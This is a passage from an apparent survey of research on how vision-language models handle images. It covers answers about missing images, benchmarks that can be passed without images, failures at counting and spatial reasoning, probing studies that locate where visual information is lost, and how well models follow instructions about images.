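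Nobody could use this trick in practice, because a user with one photograph doesn't know that a second one has the opposite answer. But the result is still good evidence that GPT-4o detected the difference between the images far more often than its answers showed.

### Answers about images that were never there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University tested what models do when a question refers to an image that isn't there. Their paper, *Mirage*, introduces Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates, birds and floor plans. The researchers gave models the questions with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 checked the replies, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor showed uncertainty counted as a "mirage".

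The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With no image, Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a crowd and read out a Texas licence plate. Asked to identify an object in the sky, Gemini 3 Pro named Mars, GPT-4.1 named Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the Moon. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described missing images more often, between 90% and 100% of the time.

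The risk is greatest in medicine. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common single results, but diagnoses of disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment, were more common in total. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model may return an alarming diagnosis instead of asking for the picture again. Chat products noticed missing images more often than the developer interfaces did, but a line stating that the message had one attachment was enough to remove this advantage.

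#### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks without the images or videos, then divided each score by the same model's score with them included. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

This ratio makes the images look less useful than they are because it does not subtract correct guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 50% by guessing without the images and 75% with them has a ratio of 67%, even though the text did not help it. One of the three medical benchmarks consists entirely of yes-or-no questions. Some results are also below the average range. For example, counts elsewhere in the paper imply that without the images, Gemini 3 Pro kept 55% of its accuracy on MMMU-Pro and 47% on MicroVQA, a test about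 microscope images.

MMMU-Pro was supposed to be hard to answer without the images, yet GPT-5.1 answered 48% of its questions correctly without them. Asadi and colleagues describe the test as having four options per question, which would make guessing easier than in the ten-option version, but 48% is still about twice the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

#### A text model that beat radiologists

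ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, it scored higher than every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Alibaba had released the base model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

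The comparison with radiologists does not measure skill at reading X-rays, since the model had none. The radiologists had to rely on the images and their medical knowledge, while the model had studied 100,000 questions of the same kind and learned which wordings go with which answers. The question-only network of 2015 beat people for the same reason. Any vision-language model fine-tuned on such data could also learn these patterns, which would raise its score without making it better at reading X-rays.

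#### When the model knows the image is missing

In the last experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when the prompt did not mention that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works differently when it assumes an image exists, drawing on hidden patterns in the benchmark, and is more cautious when told to guess. They acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. The experiment covers one model, and the added instruction may just have made it put less effort into each question. Either way, the common method of finding weak benchmark questions, which is to ask a model to guess without the image, may miss many of them.

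### What a high score without images shows

A high score without images shows that a test is weak, but the model may still use an image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models ignore images they are given, and their data contain evidence against that claim.

Researchers removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without images, then tested the three models on the rest with the images. All scores are percentages.

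| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, all questions | GPT-5.1, questions left | Gemini 3 Pro, all questions | Gemini 3 Pro, questions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 | 67.1 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (clinical images) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 | 41.1 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

No model had answered any of the 428 MMMU-Pro questions correctly from the text alone. With the images, the models got about 70% right, so they must have used the images. On the microscope questions they scored about 20%, the score expected from random guessing among five options. Filtering keeps the questions where the text points to a wrong answer, so the models may have followed the text in spite of the image, or they may be poor at reading microscope images.

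Models swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, but the gaps between them after the swap were only 1 and 2 points. With about 500 questions or fewer, chance could produce gaps of that size, so the result does not contradict the stable rankings in the MMGist audit.

Models' dependence on images is clearest when the question's text reveals little about the answer. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test about what a scene implies, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the images and videos.

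### Whether models use every image

A model can use one image and ignore the others that came with it. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) investigated this by checking 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 public benchmarks. A filter first caught questions that four small models could each answer from a single image. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then examined the rest separately, and a person settled their disagreements.

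The audit found that one image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. In MaRVL, which tests statements about pairs of photographs, one image or the text alone was enough for 55.8%. A no-image control would not detect most of these questions, because answering them still requires one image. The audit is not exact, since its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 82.6% of a sample, but the reviewers agreed with each other no more often.

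To find out how much one image contributes, Cho and colleagues turned the other images grey and computed

recovery = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only)

Across 23 open models, one image gave a median of 78% of the accuracy gain from all the images on questions that the audit had removed, and 18% on those it had kept. A model that scores 30% from the text alone and 60% with all the images would therefore score 53% on the removed questions and 35% on the kept ones with one image.

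Models also relied on one image when a question required several. For three open models, between 75% and 85% of the wrong answers to such questions matched an answer the same model had given when shown only one of the images. A wrong option picked at random would match one of those answers about half the time.

The researchers also picked 400 questions that were especially hard for open models and checked each by hand. On these, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.1%, GPT-6 Astra 62.8%, and the best open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 60.7%. The experiment on repeated wrong answers covered only open models, so it does not show whether the closed models fail for the same reason.

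Reinforcement learning can reinforce the habit, since GRPO gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model used one image or all of them. Cho and colleagues changed how the reward is shared among the tokens of a response. For each token, they calculate

σ = log p(token given all images) − log p(token given the best single image)

where the best single image is the one that makes the token most probable. If one image explains a token, σ is close to zero. Tokens with a high σ then receive a larger share of the credit for a right answer and of the penalty for a wrong one.

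On the full benchmark, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 40.7% to 46.7%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary GRPO on the same data. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 65.7% to 70.6%, compared with 66.7% for GRPO. When the researchers shuffled the σ values among the tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.3%, so the gain depended on crediting the right tokens. The trained models repeated one-image answers less often than those trained with GRPO, by up to 7.7 points, and their scores on ten single-image tests stayed level or improved.

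## Counting, spatial relations and other things the models fail to see

A question that can't be answered without the image may still test specialist knowledge or long reasoning more than vision. Several research groups have therefore written questions that most people can answer at a glance, such as which way a dog faces or how many circles overlap. Leading models failed many of these in 2024 and 2025. By late 2026 the best models matched people at reading text and judging flat layouts, but they still miscounted objects and drew imprecise outlines.

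### Picture pairs that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of pictures that are visibly different but have almost the same CLIP embedding. For comparison they used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. A pair qualified if the cosine similarity between its two embeddings was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

For 150 such pairs, the researchers identified how the two pictures differ and wrote questions about the difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 300 questions. A model earns credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Among the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat random guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

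GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine kinds of detail, including orientation, quantity, viewpoint and text. For each kind, Tong and colleagues then tested ten CLIP-style encoders on 15 pairs of pictures with descriptions. OpenAI's original CLIP matched both pictures to their descriptions in 19.3% of pairs, and the best of the newer encoders did so in 39.3%. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two kinds of detail, colour and an object's state. On orientation, no encoder got more than 4 of the 15 pairs right.

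LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's encoder, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. But the correlation comes from only nine data points, and some details may be hard for any system. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of the encoder's role because it changed the encoder's output and kept the rest of LLaVA's design. As Tong and colleagues increased the share of DINOv2 features, MMVP scores rose until it reached 75%, but the model became worse at following instructions. Alternating visual tokens from the two encoders improved MMVP scores without that loss.

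### Simple shapes and altered logos

BLINK, another 2024 benchmark, turned older computer-vision problems into multiple-choice questions that people can answer "within a blink". According to *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024), its tasks include fitting a jigsaw piece, judging which of two points is farther away, working out how a camera moved between two views, and telling a real photograph from an AI-generated one. A successor, *BLINK-Twice* (2025), found that step-by-step reasoning only partly improved results, because models that reason in text still depended on their first reading of the image.

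*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BlindTest, whose images show lines, circles, squares or letters on a plain background. The questions require almost no knowledge. Scores in the table are percentages.

| Task | Random guessing | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
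| How many times two lines cross | 33.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.0 | 86.7 | 93.6 |
| Which letter of a word has a circle around it | 5.8 | 79.4 | 87.9 |
| Number of overlapping circles | 20.0 | 39.4 | 66.5 |
| Number of overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 31.0 | 77.7 |
| Number of nested squares | 25.0 | 75.0 | 92.1 |
| Rows and columns in a grid | 4.6 | 47.4 | 74.3 |
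| Coloured paths between two stations on a map | 33.3 | 48.9 | 58.2 |

The models averaged 58.1% over all tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 77.8%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100% but did not test this.

All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time. With six or more, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "5" in 99.7% of cases, which suggests that the five rings of the Olympic logo influenced its answers. Familiarity also affected how well the models counted the rows and columns of grids. They were right 34% of the time when the grids were empty and almost twice as often when every cell contained a word, as in the tables found in documents.

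The models also did worse when shapes or letters were crowded together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted every circle and pentagon correctly once they were far enough apart, and all the models identified the circled letter more often when there were spaces between letters. Image size made little difference to most results.

#### A chicken with three legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, measured how much familiar answers sway models. They changed one element of well-known things, for example by giving a chicken a third leg, an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, or a chessboard an extra row, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" People reviewed all the images and rejected poor or debatable ones.

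The five models tested, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones. Accuracy was 1.0% on birds with an extra leg, 2.5% on mammals with an extra leg and 0.4% on car logos. In 75.7% of cases, the answer matched what common knowledge would predict.

HallusionBench had already shown that models repeat remembered facts about edited images, but its questions sometimes contained the false statement. In this test the wording was neutral, so the false suggestion came from the picture or the model's training. Two variations support this. Writing the brand name on the image lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Erasing the background, such as the shoe around the logo, raised accuracy by 21 points, though most answers were still wrong.

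The bias does not always come from memory. The researchers also drew new grids in which the number of dots or marks in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. For that cell, models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% with longer reasoning, then declined as the reasoning got longer still.

The same pattern appears with optical illusions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models gave the same answer after an edit to the illusion reversed the correct answer.

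### Ability by ability in September 2026

*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) tested 18 models on spatial relations, using photographs of the same objects in different arrangements, such as a dog under a table and on top of it. All of them did poorly. BLIP scored 56%, though it had come close to human accuracy on VQAv2 after training on that dataset. The researchers found little reliable information about spatial relations in LAION-2B, a large web dataset used to train many such models, but giving more weight to captions with prepositions did not solve the problem.

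*SpatiaLab* (February 2026) found that models still trailed people on questions about position, depth, size and navigation in realistic scenes. When models had to write their own answers, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 40.9%, while people scored 64.9%.

By September, Rasheed and colleagues had found that GPT-6 Astra reached human level in spatial reasoning on flat images. They tested six general models on 34 abilities, using 55 benchmarks and each model's strongest suitable reasoning setting. The table shows ten of these abilities, and the column for specialised models gives the best earlier system where the study includes one. Scores are out of 100, except in the last two rows. Those rows show errors, so lower is better.

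| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Next best of the six | People | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 | – |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 91.7 | 89.3 | – |
| Spatial reasoning in flat images | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 | – |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D and across views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 | – |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 77.0 | 96.5 | – |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 | – |
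| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 | 61.1 |
| Microscope and pathology images | 23.8 | 23.1 | 82.0 | 57.1 |
| Depth (error) | 0.63 | 0.82 | – | 0.44 |
| 3D reconstruction (error) | 1.40 | 1.72 | – | 0.61 |

All six models read text and documents well, and even the weakest beat the human score on documents and charts. Astra is far ahead of the others in 3D reasoning, although it trailed people by a wide margin on Humanity's Sixth Sense. The models differ most in locating objects. Astra scored 89.1 at drawing boxes around objects and Claude Fable 5 scored 31.1, although the two were much closer at describing documents.

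Rasheed and colleagues conclude that general models do best on tasks that depend on meaning and worst on tasks that need exact output. Estimating distances and rebuilding a scene in three dimensions need accurate measurement, and Astra's reconstruction error was 2.3 times that of the specialised model. In pathology slides, Astra could often locate cell nuclei but could not reliably name their type. In one restoration test, Astra directed an image generator to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, and the result looked plausible but showed five pins instead of four.

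The human scores in these averages come from the individual benchmarks, which tested different people under different conditions. The study's 55 benchmarks include BLINK, BlindTest and the altered images from Vo and colleagues, but it gives only one figure per ability, so we can't tell how many of the older failures remain.

### Why another test puts counting at 27.5%

The same model does much worse on *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November 2026 by a group mostly at ByteDance. Its 2,876 short-answer questions range from reading unusual lettering to following a line through a tangle. Three adults had to answer each question correctly on their own within 60 seconds, and they could zoom in. The researchers also rejected questions that were ambiguous, needed outside knowledge or had answers that could be inferred from the text.

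Eight models answered each question three times, and a question counted as solved if any of a model's three answers was right. GPT-6 Astra solved the most, 65.6%, followed by Qwen3.8-Max at 63.9%. Astra also did best on the 131 counting questions, but it solved only 36 of them (27.5%), and the eight models averaged 16.0%.

The table sets Astra's results beside those from Rasheed and colleagues. The abilities match only roughly, and scores are percentages.

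| Ability | Rasheed and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 82.7 | 27.5 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 58.0 |
| Charts | 92.8 | 78.7 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 83.4 |

A difference in how the tests were built probably accounts for most of the gap in counting. After people had approved the questions, Su and colleagues removed those that models already solved. Suppose a model answers a share s of a pool of questions correctly, and screening removes a share r of the pool, all of it from questions that the model gets right. Its new score is

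score after screening = (s − r) / (1 − r)

If Astra gets 827 of 1,000 counting questions right and screening removes 761 of those, it gets 66 of the remaining 239 right, or 27.6%. The model counts as well as before, but its score is lower because screening removed most of the questions it gets right. HumanSightBench therefore measures the errors that remain on questions people find easy, not how often a user with an ordinary counting question would get a wrong answer.

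This calculation shows only that screening could produce the whole gap. Su and colleagues do not say which models they used for screening, what threshold they set or how many questions they dropped. If they screened with an earlier model, a newer one might solve many of the questions the earlier one missed. This may be why Astra did nearly as well on HumanSightBench at telling similar things apart. If they screened with one of the eight tested models, that model's score would be unfairly low.

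HumanSightBench counts a question as a success if any one of three answers is correct, which raises its scores, so Astra's accuracy on a single attempt must be 27.5% or lower. Its questions may be harder, though, which would lower the scores. One requires counting the rings in a picture that have the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. Three people would have had to count almost two rings a second to finish within the time limit, which fits poorly with the rule against questions that need extensive manual counting.

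In an earlier round of testing, 61.8% of the counting questions were not solved by any of the eight models in any of three attempts. Asked to count the rings, Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three attempts, and Qwen3.8-Max answered 39, 34 and 28. Other errors resembled the older biases. All four models in the comparison read the misspelt word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout". They also judged that a fox was looking towards the viewer because its head faced forward, though its eyes were turned to the left.

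### Drawing what the picture contains

A model that names an object correctly may still be unable to mark it in the image. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 54 classic vision tasks, such as outlining cell nuclei, finding the edges of objects, tracing cracks and drawing the part of an object hidden behind something else.

Models normally solve tasks like those in MarrBench by writing code that processes the pixels, so the results mostly reflect how well the code works. MarrBench lets the model view the image, enlarge parts of it and lay a coordinate grid over it, but gives the model's code no access to the image. The model has to write a program that draws the answer from what it perceived. The researchers rerun that program in an environment without images, compare the drawing with the correct one, and reject programs that contain a copy of the image.

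| Model | Score out of 100 | Extra credit for coarse features over exact pixels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.2 | 24.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.8 | 35.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.1 | 25.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1 | 16.8 |

All ten models in the study scored 14.0 to 36.4 points higher for getting the overall content right than for placing it accurately on the same tasks. On a microscope image of glands, Gemini 4 Argon and two other models traced all 11, while Qwen3.8-Max drew 12 straight strips and scored 3.5. On retinal blood vessels, the best general model scored 18.8 and a small network built for the task scored 97.5. These results agree with Rasheed and colleagues' finding that models are worse at exact geometry than at recognition.

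MarrBench's ranking of the top three models is not reliable. Of the 54 tasks, 49 have one test input, each model attempted each task once, and the three models' uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The gap of more than 20 points between them and Qwen3.8-Max is much more reliable. Real photographs were harder than computer-drawn scenes. Gemini scored 40.8 on the tasks with real images and 73.8 on the others, though the two groups contain different kinds of task.

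A low score can have causes other than poor vision. A model may perceive an outline correctly, then lose track of it over dozens of steps or write a program that draws it badly. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not separate these causes.

### Where the information goes missing

A wrong answer could come from the encoder, the connector or the language model. Researchers use probes to find out which. A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's internal vectors to predict a known fact about the image. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that fact.

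#### Evidence against the encoder and the connector

MMVP suggests that the encoder discards details, but its image pairs were chosen by comparing whole-image embeddings. LLaVA passes the language model a vector for every patch, and two images with nearly identical embeddings might still have different patch vectors.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed the patch vectors, averaged over the image, in two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5. One probe detected whether two circles overlapped, and the other counted how often two lines crossed. Both were at least 99.47% accurate on the encoder's output and 99.58% on the connector's output. The models' own answers were 73% and 84% accurate for the circles, and 33% and 38% for the lines, where random guessing scores 33%. The details reached the language model, but it often failed to turn them into correct answers.

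This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 8,880 labelled pictures of circles and 4,410 of lines, while the models had no training on either task. The probes also generalised less well than their scores imply, because those trained only on circles that were far apart did badly on circles that were close together.

A study of 3D reasoning from October 2026 gives a fairer comparison. Its pictures show an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two opposite sides, and the model must count the blocks of each colour. An answer is correct only if every number is right. People answered correctly 93.3% of the time, and the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time. To examine Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations, the researchers then trained both probes and the model itself on the same 800 example objects.

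| Source of the answer | All colour counts right (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, as released | 3.0 |
| Probe on the encoder's output | 61.7 |
| Probe on the connector's output | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after fine-tuning its language model only | 68.6 |
| People | 93.3 |

The probe did no worse after the connector than before it, so the connector lost nothing the probe could use. Fine-tuning with the encoder and connector frozen raised accuracy from 3.0% to 68.6%. The image information must therefore have already contained the counts, and the language model had not learned to extract them. The model also counted far better (52.4%) when the same blocks appeared as separate flat tiles, so part of the difficulty lies in combining two views of a solid object.

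Probes that averaged the patch vectors and learned from only 100 objects recovered the full counts at most 3.5% of the time. The successful probes could attend to individual patches and had eight times as many examples. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. The 65.0% is still well below the human score, so the encoder may also lose some information, though the probes were still improving as the number of training objects grew.

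Fine-tuning did not teach the model to apply its counts to a related question. When asked which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text.

Neither probe study rules out heavy image compression in the connector as a cause of failure, and connectors that compress heavily did much worse on documents and charts in the Kyutai comparison. But low image resolution does not explain the failures on simple shapes and altered logos, because image size had little effect in both cases. The extra encoder features that DeepStack supplies also brought only modest gains.

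#### When the model has the information and answers otherwise

Language priors are one reason a model may not use the visual information it has. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined cases where the image contradicts the answer a model would expect from the words. The visual information was clearly present inside the models even when they gave the expected answer. Larger models favoured the image more often. In InternVL2, the final layer scored the colour in the image above the expected colour in 58% of cases with the 8-billion-parameter version and 87% with the 26-billion-parameter version.

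The logo and animal results fit this account. Models that could count three stripes on a real Adidas logo answered "3" for a logo with four. But those experiments did not include probes, so they do not show whether the models encoded the fourth stripe.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a related failure in six open models, using 83 examples where changes to the image hardly affected Qwen3-VL's output. Probes on each model's own encoder could tell the changed images from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy. Judging by the published gaps between the two measures, the models' answers changed in no more than about 13% of cases. But a probe that guesses would be right about half the time, so the encoders' advantage is smaller than it looks. Detecting a change in an image is also easier than knowing how it affects the answer.

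Finding information with a probe does not prove that the model uses it. Researchers test this with patching, in which they replace some of a model's internal vectors during one run with vectors from another and check whether the answer changes. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) patched LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present. When the models answered wrongly, their middle layers still contained the right answer in 68% to 91% of cases. Yet patching whole layers never meaningfully changed the answer, and neither did any of 12,600 patches to individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Only one head, in InternVL3, had a clear effect.

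*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* reports much larger effects, with patching the whole sequence switching 60% to 84% of outputs. But these outputs switched from the answer in the image to the expected one, so the experiment shows how to make a correct model wrong. The paper's attempts to make models follow the image more often gained at most 3.8%.

These results trace much of the trouble with simple tasks to the language model, at least in the open models that researchers can probe. Models seem to fail in different ways on different questions, so the results do not show that a single fix exists. Zhang separates errors where the model never perceived the object, errors where the information is present but does not affect the answer, and errors where an expectation overrides it. A classifier could assign errors to these types with more than 60% accuracy in all three models. The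 corrections Zhang tried for each type relied on knowing the right answers in advance, so they are evidence that the types differ but are not a practical method.

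## Following instructions about images

A model can fail an instruction about an image in two ways. It may misread the part of the picture the instruction refers to, or it may read the picture correctly but ignore a requirement for the answer, such as a word limit, a file format or a ban on mentioning something. Many tests combine both failures in one score, although training that fixes one often leaves the other almost unchanged.

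### Marking an instruction part by part

*VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) was an early, broad test of whole answers. It contains 592 requests of 70 kinds, from gardening tips to a title for a country song based on the words on a jeep's wheel cover. For each image, an annotator wrote a caption with the details needed for the request. GPT-4 answered the request from that caption, and people discarded the incorrect answers. When judges compared the remaining reference answers with those of vision-language models, they preferred the best model's answer in only 27% of its comparisons.

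On 150 of the images, GPT-4 followed the request correctly 91% of the time with these captions and 31% with BLIP-2's general ones. Most requests therefore depended on details that a general description leaves out. But a judge's vote doesn't show whether the losing model misread the picture or ignored the request.

*MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) splits each instruction into parts and divides 10 points among them. The parts fall into eight types, including describing something, keeping to a set length, writing in a genre and taking the viewpoint of someone in the picture. GPT-4o scores each part.

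One photograph shows a dog, a car and a person playing a guitar. The instruction has four constraints: answer from the dog's viewpoint with its head still, list two objects it can see, use bullet points, and stay within 20 words.

| Model | Dog's viewpoint (4 points) | Two objects (2) | Bullet points (2) | Within 20 words (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
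| XComposer2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

GPT-4o listed the car, which the dog could see only by turning around. InternVL named three objects, and XComposer2 wrote a sentence instead of bullet points. All three models scored 8, but only GPT-4o misjudged the scene. A program could check the word limit and the bullet points, but only a judge that understands the scene can decide what the dog can see.

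GPT-4o scored highest of the 29 models tested in 2024, at 88.6%. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 63.6% and InstructBLIP 38.2%. By 2025 most newer models scored above 80%, so the test no longer separated them well.

### Separate scores for form and perception

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-IFEngine*, built a harder test, MM-IFEval, with an average of 5.1 constraints per question. In 300 open-ended questions, the constraints concern the form of the answer. The other 100 questions have one right answer and depend on perception. In one, the model must list the letters that would remain visible if the right half of a poster were covered, in a set order and separated by commas.

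MM-IFEval checks constraints in three ways:

- A program checks exact requirements, such as a word count.
- A language model judges requirements that need some understanding, such as using a word or its synonyms twice.
- For tone, style or role-play, the tested model answers a second time without the constraint. The judge then compares the two answers to decide whether the constraint had the intended effect.

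| Model (2024), scores in % | Form questions | Perception questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 44.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5 | 44.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 53.4 | 43.0 | 50.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 36.8 | 16.0 | 31.6 |

GPT-4o beat Qwen2-VL-72B by 18 points on form but by only one point on perception. The overall scores don't show this difference, so a reader could conclude from them that GPT-4o was better at the whole task.

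A model can satisfy many constraints on form without the image. He, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, removed the picture and found answers that contradicted it but still passed. Their own test, VC-IFEval, has 300 cases whose constraints refer to the picture, such as describing a street only through the actions of its pedestrians. The score averages one mark for satisfying the constraints and another for answering better with the image than without it. A model that satisfied every constraint from the words alone would score 50%, so Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 67.3% is weaker than it looks.

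Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, instead used only constraints that a program can check, with an average of three per instruction. They had a model answer each candidate instruction and kept only those it answered in full. This removes contradictory constraints but also hard ones, whereas HumanSightBench's screening removed the easy ones. Qwen3-VL-8B satisfied 78.7% of the constraints. If its errors were independent, it would satisfy all three constraints in about 49% of instructions.

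### Obeying a rule and still answering correctly

Developers often put standing rules in a system message, which comes before the conversation. Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, tested 16 models on 2,258 combinations of an image, a question and such a rule. A judge model marked each response separately for obeying the rule and for answering correctly. In the last column below, an answer earns credit only if it also obeys the rule. All scores are percentages.

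| Model | Correct, default system message | Correct, with rule | Obeyed the rule | Correct and obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.1 | 52.4 | 79.4 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 83.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.1 | 46.2 | 60.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 41.9 | 52.5 | 24.2 |

Obeying the rule and answering correctly seem to be nearly independent. If they were fully independent, GPT-5.4 would do both in 40.4% of cases (0.835 × 0.484), and it did both in 40.9%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.7 gives 41.6%, and it scored 42.9%.

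Every model lost about 30% to 70% of its accuracy when the rule was added. Some of this loss may come from the marking, since the scores in the first column are from the benchmark that supplied the questions, which may mark answers differently.

Rules that depend on the image, such as adopting a persona only if a person is in the picture, were the hardest type for 14 of the 16 models. The other two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the most trouble with rules about background knowledge. *Video-IFBench* (2026) tested more than 20 models on video and found that they struggled most with long lists of constraints, constraints on meaning, and instructions whose next step depends on what the video shows.

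### Why models drop constraints

Many of the datasets used to train vision-language models contain mostly short answers. InstructBLIP, which often replied in one word, scored far lower on MIA-Bench than LLaVA-1.5, which was trained with prompts that specified when to answer briefly. Other differences between the two models may also have contributed to the gap. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap between open and closed models on MM-IFEval to a shortage of open training data with precise constraints.

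Training on images may also weaken a language model's ability to follow text instructions, but the evidence is indirect. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, a 2024 successor to LLaVA-1.5, scored 50.7 on IFEval, a text-only test of instruction following. After Ding and colleagues trained it on 23,000 pairs of better and worse answers to instructions with constraints, it scored 69.1. The model may have recovered a skill that its language model had before image training, or learned it from the new data. Ding and colleagues did not test the original language model, so it is unclear which happened.

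Keeping text in the training mixture probably limits any loss of text abilities. Those abilities barely changed in the joint-training experiment, where 70% of the mixture was text.

Skill at following text instructions also doesn't fully carry over to tasks with images. Yeo and Kim compared five models on system messages that the user contradicts. Qwen3-VL-8B was the best of the five on a text-only test, but with images it obeyed 17.3% of the rules, fewer than InternVL3.5-8B (19.9%).

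Models also follow instructions less reliably over a long conversation. *MMMT-IF* (2024) scatters instructions through a conversation about images and uses code to check whether later answers follow them. Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse as instructions accumulated, as did GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a lesser extent. The models mainly had trouble finding earlier instructions and working out how they applied, rather than carrying them out. Yeo and Kim also cite research in which a system message had less influence on text-only models as the conversation grew.

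Adding constraints greatly lowers pass rates even without images. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 language models in conversations of several turns. Most models' pass rates with three constraints were only about a third of their pass rates with one. A model that passes 41% of the time with one constraint would therefore pass about 14% of the time with three. That is twice the 7% expected if it met each constraint independently, so some conversations must be easier than others whatever the constraints.

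### What further training improves

The next table shows MM-IFEval scores before and after further training. Ding and colleagues used preference training in which the worse answer in each pair came from a model that had not received the constraints. Xiao and colleagues used GRPO, with a reward equal to the share of constraints the response satisfied.

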